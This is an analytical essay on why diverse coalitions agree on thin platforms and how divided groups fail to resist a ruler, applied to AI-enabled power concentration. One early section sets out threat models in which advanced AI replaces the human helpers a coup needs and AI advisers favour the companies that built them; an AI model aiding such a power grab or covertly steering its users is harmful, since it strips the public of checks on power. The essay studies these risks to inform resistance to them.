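# Why broad coalitions form around minimal shared platforms, and what this means for the concentration of power

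## What the claim says and why it matters for AI

A coalition is a set of groups that act together for a purpose while keeping their own aims and organisations. Parties form coalitions to run a government, states form them to fight wars, and campaign groups form them to get a law passed or defeated. A coalition's platform is the set of demands or policies that its members publicly commit to, which can be a single sentence or a programme for four years in office.

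A common claim about coalitions is that the more diverse their members are, the less their shared platform tends to contain, and that this affects who can gain power, hold it, or stop others from taking it. "Diverse" here means that the members want different things, regardless of how many members there are. Twenty parishes of one church could probably agree on a long document, while a church, a trade union and a chamber of commerce might struggle to agree on a single page.

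The usual explanation is that every group has limits on how far it will move from its own position to reach a deal. The political scientist Paul Warwick called these limits "policy horizons" in *When Far Apart Becomes Too Far Apart* (2005), a study of how parties in West European parliaments form governments. Each new member brings its own limits, so as a coalition widens, the set of policies every member can accept can shrink but cannot grow. Broad coalitions only tend to have short platforms, however, because members can also trade with one another, and groups that trade can end up with a very long platform.

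A short platform can still be specific. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) adds the opposite case, in which the writers of a constitution agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing on much else. A coalition can use either method. Its members can agree to stop a particular building without agreeing on why, or they can agree on "fair development" without settling whether that building should go ahead. The difference matters in practice because people who have agreed to stop a building can tell whether they have won.

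### One town, three platforms

Suppose a company wants to open a casino in a town. The churches object to gambling. The unions object because the company hires no union labour, and the shopkeepers object because the casino would have its own shops and restaurants. Each group also wants something else from the town council. The churches want shops to close on Sundays, the unions want a higher local minimum wage, and the shopkeepers want a lower tax on shops.

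The scores below are invented. They show how much each group would gain or lose from each measure, compared with the casino opening and nothing else changing.

| Measure | Churches | Unions | Shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the casino | +10 | +6 | +8 |
| Close shops on Sundays | +5 | +1 | −3 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 0 | +6 | −4 |
| Cut the tax on shops | −1 | −2 | +8 |

We assume the casino opens unless all three groups work together. The open casino is then the fallback outcome if they fail to agree, and it scores zero for everyone.

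The easiest platform to write is just "no casino". This is a minimal shared platform, one that includes only what every member already accepts. The churches get 10, the unions 6 and the shopkeepers 8.

They could do better by trading. In a logroll, each member backs the others' demands in return for support for its own. De Marchi and Laver (2023), in *The Governance Cycle in Parliamentary Democracies*, describe politicians who concede on issues they care less about in exchange for concessions on issues they care more about. If the town's groups adopt all four measures, the churches get 14, the unions 11 and the shopkeepers 9, which is more than each would get from the minimal platform. But some of the promised measures may never be delivered. If the council closes the shops on Sundays and raises the minimum wage but doesn't cut the tax, the shopkeepers get 1, compared with 8 under the minimal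 platform. Such trades should be easiest when the partners care about different things, although Dumont et al. found a more mixed pattern in Western European governments formed between 1945 and 2019.

The groups could also compromise. Shops might open on Sunday afternoons only, which gives the churches about half of what they wanted at about half the cost to the shopkeepers. The platform then covers a disputed subject, with a position that neither side would have picked. Some disputes can't be split this way. A casino half the size might satisfy a shopkeeper, but the churches would object to a casino of any size.

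How much the members will accept depends on how bad the fallback outcome is for them. Stopping the casino is worth 8 to the shopkeepers, so if the others insisted, they would accept both Sunday closing and the higher wage, a combined loss of 7, with no tax cut in return. If the casino would ruin them, and stopping it were worth 20, they would accept much larger losses. A bad fallback therefore lets very different groups stay together. It also lets the toughest bargainer among them demand more, which can make the platform longer.

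### Blocking, governing and seizing power

Whether a short platform is enough depends on what the coalition is trying to do. A blocking coalition forms to stop or remove something, and one shared demand can be enough for that. If churches, unions and shopkeepers unite against a permit, they can disband once the council refuses it. Many blocking coalitions are also negative coalitions, whose members agree on little beyond whom or what they oppose.

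A governing coalition forms to hold office and keep making decisions. Had the three groups won the council itself, agreeing on "no casino" would not have settled what to do with the fairground, let alone how to write next year's budget. De Marchi and Laver start from the point that the members of any government have to decide many issues, some of which divide them sharply.

A coalition built to block something can run into trouble when it has to do something else. Nellie Bowles's *Fighting Big Tech Makes for Some Uncomfortable Bedfellows*, in the New York Times, reported that progressives campaigning against the large technology companies had found themselves alongside conservatives. Sabeel Rahman, then president of the progressive think tank Demos, was wary of the new allies. Both camps wanted to take power from the companies, but they would then have to agree on who got it. Growth can cause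 similar friction, even in a coalition that never gets close to governing. The Public Welfare Foundation's *ORS PWF Coalition Conditions Report* (2025) describes how participants in the Global Health Technologies Coalition found that diverging priorities began to hinder progress as membership grew. They advised agreeing on founding principles early. This is one coalition's view of its own history, and it is consistent with the claim but does not test it.

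A power-seizing coalition forms to take control of a state or another institution by means its rules don't allow. It may have no platform in the usual sense, since its members can settle privately who gets what, and it can be very small. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. It explains such cases by citing the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats coups as coordination games, in which each person's best move depends on what they expect the others to do. Ten soldiers cannot defeat an army, but they can win if every other unit stays in barracks because it expects the rest to do the same.

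Keeping power takes more people than that. A ruler's winning coalition consists of the supporters whose backing the ruler needs, such as army commanders, senior officials or party bosses. These supporters may be tempted to expel one another. A ruling group is a self-enforcing coalition when no subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would gain by doing so.

### Why AI raises the question

So far every ruler has needed helpers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that rulers also depend on people of lower rank. Totalitarian states still need people to staff their security services, and the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has historically given states a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. This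 dependence matters because helpers have aims of their own and can refuse an order, warn the victims or change sides.

AI might reduce the number of people needed to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contrasts traditional coups, which take many conspirators, with one that a small group could run using highly advanced AI. This would be an AI-enabled power grab, an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human helpers. A forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, argues that once hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Mythos model spreads, the "minimum viable coalition" for a targeted political disruption shrinks considerably.

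The number of opponents could also change, though the direction is harder to predict. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. A state can imprison a disloyal official but cannot try or jail an AI agent, so machines would not be loyal in the human sense. Automation would also leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. However, 80,000 Hours argues that if machines did all the economic and military work, people would have no labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings would be less effective. A ruler could then face more opponents but have less to fear from each of them.

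The danger is power concentration, in which a small number of people come to make the important decisions without effective checks. A power grab can be a step towards this without completing it. No single institution today makes all the important decisions, as 80,000 Hours observes, so a group that captured one government might still be far from controlling the rest. Other governments, companies and publics would then have time to combine against it, though whether they would is an open question.

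### Two readings of the same fact

On the optimistic reading, people need only a minimal platform to oppose concentrated power. Churches, unions and shopkeepers can agree that nobody should rule them unchecked without agreeing about Sunday trading. 80,000 Hours argues that preventing extreme concentration is in the interest of almost everyone, including most of today's powerful people, who could lose out to a rival. People might not even need to meet to settle on a platform. A rule such as "nobody cancels an election" can serve as a focal point, an outcome or rule that people expect one another to settle on, so each can act on it without negotiating. Short platforms are better suited to this because strangers can more easily expect one another to follow a simple rule than a long agreement.

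Some people have already tried to build alliances on this basis. *We are fighting a shared battle*, another forum post, urged the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps to treat the AI companies as their common opponent, although the two have often kept apart. Since then, a much broader and stranger alliance has formed in American politics to restrain AI.

On the pessimistic reading, nearly everyone has the same interest but probably won't act on it in time. The casino company can file its plans in stages, so that the shopkeepers learn about the restaurants only after the council has issued the permit. It can also divide and rule, harming one group while paying or sparing the others so that they do not combine. If it drops the shops and restaurants from the plan, the shopkeepers have little left to fight about, and the churches and unions are too weak without them. Even if the alliance wins, one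 member can end up in control. Suppose the unions have the only paid staff, so they keep the mailing list, talk to the press and pick the candidates when the alliance decides to run for the council. A year later the casino plan has been defeated, but the unions run the town thanks to votes that churchgoers cast against gambling.

80,000 Hours supports the pessimists with an argument specific to AI. People amassing power have an incentive to interfere with everyone else's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate. They could keep AI projects secret or aim tailored persuasion at individual legislators. The AI advisers that people consult might favour the companies that built them, and events might move too fast for people to follow without the best systems. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this is the least studied of the routes to concentration it describes, and its list of mechanisms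 is tentative.

The two readings differ on three points that are observable, at least in past cases: whether the alliance forms before the power-seeker is secure, whether it survives a good offer to one of its members, and who is in charge after it wins. An alliance could pass one of these tests and fail another, so which reading is right may differ from stage to stage.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Formal theory can show precisely which assumptions produce a thin platform or a failed resistance, but its models have to be simple. De Marchi and Laver consider a realistic model of how governments form, govern and fall to be beyond traditional formal analysis, so they use computer simulations of politicians who follow rules of thumb. Theoretical predictions can also clearly differ from what happens. Most bargaining models predict that a party's power comes from its ability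 to form different majorities, but real parties mostly get shares in proportion to their votes. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, studied that mismatch in a laboratory experiment. Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time and see what people do, but the stakes are small and there is no armed force.

Statistical records cover many cases with real stakes, but they are biased because alliances that never formed leave little trace, and the most diverse ones may form only when the outcome without an alliance would be terrible. Surveys and histories are better at showing why members joined and what happened to them afterwards, but it is hard to know how closely one revolution resembles another. Trials of AI systems can measure whether the technology helps people find common ground or pushes them apart, but only for the systems tested.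 The American alliance is the closest case to the question, but it is still unfinished. No state has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with machines, so every record of how rulers fell comes from a world in which they needed people to fill those roles.

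## Theory: why a wider coalition usually agrees on less

If the groups stopped the casino, they would still have to decide what to do with the empty fairground. Suppose the only question is how much of the ground to build on, from 0 to 100 per cent. The council will build on 60 per cent unless the groups agree on another figure, so 60 is the fallback. Each group has an ideal figure and accepts only figures closer to that ideal than 60 is. For example, the unions' ideal is 50, so they accept anything between 40 and 60. The groups join the talks one at a time, and every group that has joined must agree to a deal.

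| Group joining | Its ideal | What it accepts | What all members so far accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 20 | 0–60 | 0–60 |
| Churches | 40 | 20–60 | 20–60 |
| Unions | 50 | 40–60 | 40–60 |
| Sports club | 55 | 50–60 | 50–60 |
| Shopkeepers | 70 | 60–80 | Nothing |

The neighbours alone would accept any figure below 60. Once the sports club has joined, only figures between 50 and 60 are acceptable to everyone. When the shopkeepers join, those are ruled out too. The shopkeepers want more building than the council plans while everyone else wants less, so any change would make somebody worse off.

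The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of policy change on this logic in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He defined a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The winset is the set of policies that all the veto players would accept in place of the existing one. Adding a veto player can shrink this set but never enlarge it, as with Warwick's policy horizons. Moving two veto players further apart along the same line cannot enlarge it either.

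The number of groups matters less than where they stand. If the neighbours and the sports club had begun the talks, the range would have been 50 to 60 from the start, and the churches and unions could have joined without narrowing it. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, called such newcomers "absorbed" because a veto player whose position lies between those of existing ones rules out nothing that they had not already ruled out. The shopkeepers were different because they stood on the far side of the fallback. Tsebelis argued similarly that President Clinton's health plan failed because the existing policy lay between the positions of the president, the House and the Senate, which left room for small changes at most.

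### What a worse fallback changes

Now suppose the company has bought the fairground and will build on all of it unless the groups agree on something else. The fallback moves from 60 to 100. The neighbours, churches and unions now accept any figure, the sports club accepts anything above 10, and the shopkeepers accept anything above 40. All five would therefore accept any figure between 40 and 100, even though none has changed its mind about the fairground. Agreement becomes possible once the fallback passes 70, the highest ideal in the coalition. With a fallback of 80, the shared range would be 60 to 80.

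The groups still have not chosen a figure. Nobody gains from going above 70, so they must choose a figure from 40 to 70, and within that range any change that pleases one group makes another worse off. The neighbours and the churches would press for 40, and the shopkeepers for 70. The alliance can campaign against the company while the threat lasts and postpone this argument until afterwards.

The company could also make the five groups disagree sooner by credibly promising to build on only 60 per cent. They would again have no alternative that they all preferred, even though four of them want less building than that. The concession only has to satisfy one member that the others can't do without. Anyone trying to gain power over a divided society could do the same. Because a threat to everybody unites the opposition, they could offer a programme that falls somewhere among their opponents'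 own positions, which would leave the opponents with nothing to propose together.

A platform on a single issue is one line long whatever the groups decide, so widening a coalition can shorten its platform only when there are several issues. Suppose there are 16 issues, no group is content with the fallback on any of them, and each group is as likely to want more as to want less, independently of the others. One group would want to change all 16. Two groups could expect to agree on the direction of change on 8, three groups on 4, four groups on 2 and five groups on 1. Real groups' opinions are often not independent. Parishes of one church would agree on most issues, so they could keep a long platform however many of them joined, while groups chosen for their differences might have nothing in common.

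All of this depends on every member having a veto. If the coalition can win without the shopkeepers, the other four can settle on 55. Tsebelis gave the European Community as an example. Its governments had in practice decided by unanimity until the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in the late 1980s. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. A campaign alliance falls between unanimity and majority rule, because any member can leave, but the damage depends on how much the others need that member.

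A member group that disagrees internally can make a deal easier to reach. Tsebelis compared individuals with bodies that decide by majority vote, and showed a case where three individuals could not agree on any change but three bodies in roughly the same positions could. Different majorities inside a body may accept different deals, so the body rules out fewer of them. A union with a divided membership may therefore be easier to bargain with than one whose members all want the same thing.

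Vetoes can protect a society from a would-be ruler who works through the legal process, because that person also needs the consent of everyone who holds a veto. But vetoes also obstruct people trying to fix problems, and Tsebelis argued that a political system unable to change its policies may lose its government or even its regime. In the fairground example, the deadlock at 60 is harmless if 60 is tolerable. But if the ground is flooding and the town can't agree on a drain, people might start to listen to someone who offers to dig one without everyone's consent.

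### When trading demands works

The 16 issues were separate, so nobody could logroll, giving way on one issue in return for something on another. Miller's *Logrolling* (1999) traces the word to American settlers who helped one another move logs too heavy for a single family.

A simple example shows when the practice pays. There are *n* groups, and each has one demand of its own. Meeting that demand gives the group a gain of *g* and costs every other group *c*. If the platform includes all the demands, each group gains *g* once and pays *c* for each of the other *n* − 1 demands. Everyone benefits only if

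*g* > (*n* − 1)*c*.

Let *g* = 10 and *c* = 3. The last column of the table gives the chance of delivery above which a group should still join if its demand comes due after the coalition has met all the other demands.

| Groups | Each group's net gain from a full trade | Chance of delivery needed by the group that goes last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 30% |
| 3 | 4 | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | −2 | No chance is high enough |

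The trade stops working when the coalition grows from four groups to five. Each demand then gives one group a benefit of 10 but imposes a total loss of 12 on the other four, so adopting it leaves the coalition as a whole worse off.

The example assumes that all demands have the same value and the same cost, that everyone knows the numbers, and that no group can pay another in money. The cost *c* matters most. If the groups care about different subjects and one another's demands barely affect them, *c* might be 0.5, and then a full trade benefits as many as twenty groups. Differences between groups can therefore make agreement easier or harder. A farmers' union that wants a bridge and a teachers' union that wants smaller classes have little in common but could trade easily. Two churches that want opposite rules on Sunday opening have almost everything else in common, but neither could give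 the other what it wants.

A shared demand can hold a coalition together even when the rest of its platform leaves every member worse off. Suppose stopping the casino is worth 8 to each of the five groups, and they can stop it only together. If the platform also contains all five private demands, which together leave each group 2 worse off, each ends up with 8 − 2 = 6. Every group prefers this to the casino, so none leaves, but each would have had 8 if the platform had contained only the shared demand.

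They would adopt such a platform because each group still gains 10 by getting its own demand added, whatever the others do. Miller describes how a logroll built up one member at a time can turn into a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. His example is the Smoot–Hawley Tariff, which Congress passed in 1930, and he draws on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's account of it. Riker and Brams (1973) showed formally that vote trading can help each pair of traders but harm everybody once everybody trades, because each deal imposes costs on those outside it. They thought occasional trading was probably beneficial but systematic trading was dangerous. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can also arise under a rule of unanimity, which gives every member a veto.

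A wider coalition also needs more trust, because some members must wait for their benefits. Miller imagines one person who grows apples and another who grows oranges. If the apples ripen first, their owner will hand some over only if the promise of oranges is credible, for example because a court would enforce it. In the table, two groups can trade even if they rather distrust each other, since the group that waits needs only a 30 per cent chance of delivery. In a coalition of four, the last group has already lost 9 by the time its turn comes, so it needs to be at least 90 per cent sure of getting its 10. Yet the members of a wider coalition probably know each other less well.

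Legislatures have some ways around this. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, explain legislative institutions partly as devices for enforcing bargains between members. A street movement or an alliance of campaign groups usually has no equivalent. Ordinary voters are in an even worse position. Buchanan and Tullock point out in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), that voters in a referendum can hardly trade at all, because each is a tiny part of the electorate and doesn't know when other issues will come up, and a secret ballot hides whether anyone kept a promise. So leaders of organisations can build a long platform by trading support, but millions of strangers will find it much easier to unite around something they all already want.

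A traded platform is also easier to attack from outside. Miller notes that legislators excluded from a logroll can propose to remove one or two of its projects, which benefits everyone except the few who wanted them. In the coalition of four, dropping one group's demand gives the other three 3 points each and takes 10 from the fourth. If those three accept, the fourth has no reason to stay. The same attack doesn't work on a platform whose only goal is stopping the casino, because nobody in the coalition gains by dropping it. An opponent would have to offer one of the members something new.

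Miller observes that when two people can each decide a matter alone and they trade those decisions, outsiders cannot upset the deal by voting. A general and a finance minister can exchange favours this way, but a parliamentary opposition trying to assemble a majority cannot. If this is right, a small circle of office-holders might find it easier to keep a complicated bargain than the broad alliance that wants to remove them.

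### How large a coalition should be

A coalition that already has enough support to win seems to have little reason to add another member, who would bring more demands. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), William Riker predicted that, under certain conditions, winning coalitions will be only as large as they need to be. This is the best-known prediction about coalitions. *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"* (Damiani 2026) lists the conditions: the players are rational, they have perfect information, they can make payments to one another, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the winners gain, the losers lose.

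The argument depends mainly on the zero-sum condition. In an example from the debate that followed, any three of five players can outvote the rest. A coalition of three takes 30 from the two losers, so each winner gets 10. A coalition of four takes 20 from the one loser, so each winner gets 5. A coalition of all five has nobody to take from and gets nothing. Three members of a four-person coalition could therefore double their share by expelling the fourth.

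The fourth player might pay to stay in the coalition, however. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, recounts Robert Butterworth's objection that expulsion would turn the fourth player's gain of 5 into a loss of 15, so that player could give 6 to each of the others, leaving them with 11 apiece, and still lose only 13. Riker replied that this would give a three-player coalition 33, when the rules set its value at 30. Kenneth Shepsle then pointed out that neither side had tied its argument to a formal definition of a stable outcome, and concluded that competition pushes coalitions towards the minimum size but does not necessarily keep them there. Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith eventually proved the principle for a large class of games, but they had to assume that every subgroup within a coalition gets at least what it could obtain by itself. In Damiani's judgement,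 the principle had by then lost much of its simplicity and supposed predictive power.

Riker also expected larger coalitions when information was poor. In one of his examples, two blocs of 48 votes compete for five independent voters, and 51 votes are needed to win. Each bloc needs three of the five, but since neither can be sure who will accept, it makes sense to approach four or all five, so some coalitions end up larger than necessary. Riker expected coalitions that were much too large to shrink. His example was Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829 at the head of a party to which nearly everybody claimed to belong. According to Riker, Jackson drove some of these people out, which made the party worth having.

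Riker's argument may not apply to a coalition that only wants to stop something, because such a coalition usually isn't dividing a prize. The unions gain 6 from stopping the casino whether two other groups help them or twenty, so they have no reason to turn anyone away. People who seize a treasury do have to divide it, and each extra accomplice takes a share. If Riker is right, people attempting a power grab therefore have a motive to keep their numbers down that the people resisting it usually lack. The resisters' advantage may not last, because an alliance that wins and takes office has jobs and budgets to share out, and its largest members may begin to wonder which of the others they still need.

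The size principle leaves out what the members believe. In *Conflict of Interest* (1970), Robert Axelrod argued that parties prefer partners with similar aims and so form coalitions of neighbours on the political spectrum. Suppose five parties, from left to right, hold 28, 6, 23, 18 and 25 of 100 seats. The smallest majority consists of the first and third parties, with 51. Axelrod would expect them to include the small party between them, for a total of 57, even though they don't need its votes. Tsebelis's idea of absorption helps to explain why they lose little by doing so, since a party that stands between two partners doesn't rule out anything they could otherwise have agreed on. *Coalition Formation Theories Revisited* (2006) compared rules of this kind with real governments and found that both Riker's and Axelrod's did better than the assumption that parties try to maximise their voting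 power.

Even so, oversized governments, which include more parties than they need for a majority, are common. According to Tuttnauer, in *Supersize me*, they have historically been almost as frequent in democracies as governments of the minimum size, and they are the norm in Finland, Switzerland and Israel. In *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies* (2004), Volden and Carrubba tested five explanations with data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998, and found the most support for the explanation that oversized governments form when coalition bargains are harder to maintain. This fits the earlier theory in Carrubba and Volden's *Coalitional Politics and Logrolling in Legislative Institutions* (2000), in which a group of legislators trading votes grows just large enough to keep its members cooperating. An extra partner can let the coalition keep its majority,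 and honour its other promises, if one party gets what it wanted and then leaves. It can also prevent any single party from extracting concessions by threatening to bring down the government.

Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, gives another reason why some coalitions are wide. A large party near the centre can govern alone or with few partners because the other parties struggle to unite against it. A smaller, less central party has to bring in more partners. Volden and Carrubba found mixed support for this.

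They found no support for the idea that oversized governments form when existing policy is more extreme. This is some evidence against the claim that a bad fallback widens coalitions, but it is a loose test. An unpopular tax code in a working democracy is a mild fallback compared with a dictatorship, and parties can usually change it with an ordinary majority. They also found that oversized coalitions of neighbouring parties occur, but apparently not for the reasons Axelrod gave.

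### Agreeing without sharing reasons

The models so far consider only groups' positions, not the reasons behind them. Those reasons matter once a coalition has to apply its platform to a case nobody foresaw. If the casino company comes back with a proposal for a bingo hall that hires union labour and has no restaurant, the churches will say that the town has already decided this question, but the unions and shopkeepers will disagree.

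Incompletely theorized agreements deliberately leave such reasons open. Sunstein values this because it promotes stability and lets people show one another respect, since nobody has to declare another person's fundamental beliefs wrong. His Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, open with John Stuart Mill's observation that people with quite different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends". The lectures suggest that such agreements matter well beyond the courts, including in democratic debate.

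In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls describes a more demanding kind of agreement, which he calls an overlapping consensus. It exists when people with different religious and philosophical outlooks all endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons found within their own outlook. A Catholic might support freedom of religion because faith must be voluntary, and a secular liberal because people should direct their own lives. Both regard the principle as morally right and differ only about its ultimate justification.

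Sunstein and Rawls seek agreement at opposite levels of abstraction. In most of Sunstein's cases, people who disagree settle on a particular result. For Rawls, the deeper the conflict, the more abstract the ideas on which people must look for common ground. A coalition that follows Sunstein might agree to oppose cancelling next spring's election, while one that follows Rawls would agree that political power must answer to citizens as free and equal persons. The narrow agreement is easier to reach, and violations are obvious. The broad one covers cases that the people who made it never imagined, but people can accept it and still disagree about what it requires.

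Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that the parties keep only because neither can win. His example in *Political Liberalism* is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side thought rulers should uphold the true religion, and accepted toleration only while it was too weak to impose its own. In an overlapping consensus, a group that became strong enough to dominate would still support the agreed principle, because its support never depended on being weak.

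This test is useful for an alliance against a power-seeker. Its members may oppose unchecked power as such, or they may oppose only someone else having it. While they are all weak, the two attitudes are difficult to tell apart because they produce the same slogans and marches. The difference shows when one member gets the chance to rule alone. A minimal platform can't show it in advance, since people with either attitude can sign it.

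Both accounts have drawn serious objections. Ronald Dworkin, in *In Praise of Theory* (1997), replied to Sunstein that judges cannot simply stay at a low level of abstraction, because a narrow reason may conflict with other principles they accept, and they can find out only by examining those principles. A coalition has a similar problem with the bingo hall. Its members can decide each new case separately, but then they have to negotiate every time, and the early cases give little guidance about later ones. Leaving reasons unstated can also favour whoever gains from the existing arrangement, because people who think it unjust often need a broader argument to explain why.

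Jeremy Waldron argued against Rawls in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about religion, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to converge on justice but not religion. Rawls did allow that the consensus might cover a family of similar liberal views, which makes it more plausible but less definite. Other critics have objected that he counts only "reasonable" outlooks. If being reasonable includes accepting the basic liberal principles, the consensus is true more or less by definition, and it excludes the people most likely to support a power grab. Jürgen Habermas asked in 1995 whether the agreement is supposed to show that the principles are right, or only to keep society stable. Stability might be enough to stop a power-seeker, but it would have to hold among actual people, including some whom Rawls would have left out.

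## Theory: how divided groups fail to stop a ruler, and how an agreed limit helps them

Groups that all believe nobody should rule unchecked may still do nothing when someone tries to. Resistance requires sacrifice and often fails unless others join, and each group has to decide without knowing what the others will do. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast analysed this as a coordination problem among citizens, which is harder to solve because a ruler can treat some of them better than others.

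The simplest version has a ruler and two groups, here called the churches and the unions. The ruler first decides whose rights to violate, if anyone's. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge the ruler. A challenge succeeds only if both groups join it. Joining lowers a group's payoff by 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds. The payoffs below come from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which adapted Weingast's game for the laboratory. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ruler, the churches and the unions, in that order.

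| Ruler's choice | Neither group challenges | Only the churches challenge | Only the unions challenge | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both groups | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Harm the churches, pay the unions | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Harm the unions, pay the churches | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Harm both groups | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

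When the ruler harms a group, the group loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3 because the rest is wasted. Suppose the ruler harms the churches and passes 1 of the 3 to the unions. The unions get 9 if they stay out, 8 if they challenge the ruler alone and 7 if they join the churches in a challenge, so they stay out. The churches can foresee this, and challenging alone would leave them with 1 instead of 2, so they accept the loss. The ruler ends up with 8, compared with 6 for respecting everyone's rights, but the total held by the ruler and the two groups falls from 22 to 19.

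An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. If the three meet only once, there are three simple equilibria: the ruler harms the churches, the unions, or both, and nobody resists. Harming both is risky for the ruler, because each group would get 7 if they resisted together and gets only 2 if they submit. They submit because each expects the other to. Respecting everyone's rights would produce the largest total payoff, but it isn't an equilibrium, because the ruler can do better by bribing one group.

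Weingast's solution relies on the fact that rulers and citizens usually meet again. Suppose they play every year, that each year has a probability *d* of being followed by another, and that the churches will help the unions in future only if the unions help them now. If the unions help, the ruler backs down, and they get 7 this year and 8 a year afterwards. If they take the bribe, they get 9 this year, but the two groups never cooperate again, so the ruler harms both and the unions get 2 a year. Helping therefore costs them 2 now and gains them 6 in every later year, which is worthwhile if

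6*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2,

that is, if *d* is at least 1/4.

But the unions might instead expect the ruler to keep paying them and harming the churches. They would then expect 9 every year and have no self-interested reason to help. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can use repetition too, by making any group that refuses a bribe the next victim. The same people with the same interests can therefore end up free or oppressed, depending on what they expect of one another.

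### How a rule can trigger resistance

A constitution can help settle those expectations. Suppose the churches and the unions both understand that they will resist any tax levied without parliament's consent, whoever has to pay it. Each then expects the other to act, and the ruler, who would end up with 0, doesn't levy the tax. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing, because officials respect them out of self-interest and nobody outside the game has to enforce them. The limit works as a focal point, and a somewhat different one might have worked equally well if both groups had agreed on it.

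Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Tories supported Charles II while he used royal power against their rivals, the Whigs. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Declaration of Rights that followed condemned specific acts, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about religion and much else, but either party could tell if a ruler did one of these things.

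*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the argument to law in general. Ordinary people can punish offenders themselves, for instance by refusing to deal with them, but they have to agree on what deserves punishment. In this model, they can reliably agree only if the rules have qualities such as clarity, stability, openness and universality. Universality is especially important against divide and rule. If a rule protects only the churches, the unions have no reason to think that defending it today will protect them tomorrow.

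A short rule is clearer than a long programme. If an alliance has twenty demands, most of them probably matter a great deal to only one or two members, so when the ruler violates one, each group has to guess whether the others will think it worth a fight. A single limit, such as "nobody may cancel an election", leaves much less to guess but protects nothing else. A ruler could jail the other candidates and still hold the election on time. An alliance that has room for only a few limits should therefore probably choose those that protect its means of acting again, such as elections, free speech and the right to meet.

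The same reasoning applies to people inside the state. Dragu and Polborn (2013) model a ruler who depends on administrators to carry out policy. An official ordered to abuse someone's rights may fear being the only one to refuse. A legal limit that all officials know about helps each one predict what the others will do.

### Gradual, hidden and disputed violations

The discussion so far has covered a ruler who breaks the rule openly and all at once. But most transitions to autocracy since 1989 have come from elected governments rather than from coups, foreign interventions or revolts, and an elected government can often proceed in small steps.

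Suppose the ruler takes 0.9 from each group at each step, and that each group loses 1 in a successful challenge, which reverses only the latest step. A group that considers each step separately will never find resistance worthwhile, even if it is certain of support. After seven steps it has lost 6.3, which is more than the ruler took in the original game. Groups that look further ahead would accept a loss of 1 at the first step to prevent the other six. But each needs to believe that the other also sees a small breach as the start of something larger, and the ruler will presumably deny that it is. A rule with no exceptions for small breaches makes it easier for the groups to believe this about each other. Even a one-penny tax can break the rule "no tax without consent", whereas under "no oppressive taxes" people can argue about whether each increase is a breach.

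Hidden violations create a different problem. Suppose the ruler secretly does something that harms both groups, and each has a separate 80 per cent chance of finding out. A group that has found out can be only 80 per cent sure that the other has too. Whether this is enough depends on how the ruler punishes a group that challenges alone. If the punishment is *c*, a group gains 5 by challenging when the other joins and loses *c* when it doesn't, so it should act only if the probability that the other joins is at least

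*c*/(5 + *c*).

In Cason and Mui's payoffs, *c* is only 1, so a one-in-six chance of support is enough. If *c* is 20, the group has to be 80 per cent sure of support, and if *c* is 45, 90 per cent sure. A ruler who punishes that harshly could be safe even with a 64 per cent chance that both groups know what happened.

Divided groups lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A ruler who cancels an election on television creates common knowledge of the breach. If two journalists separately discover a secret order, it can become common knowledge only if they publish it. Independent newspapers and open trials therefore help citizens coordinate as well as informing them.

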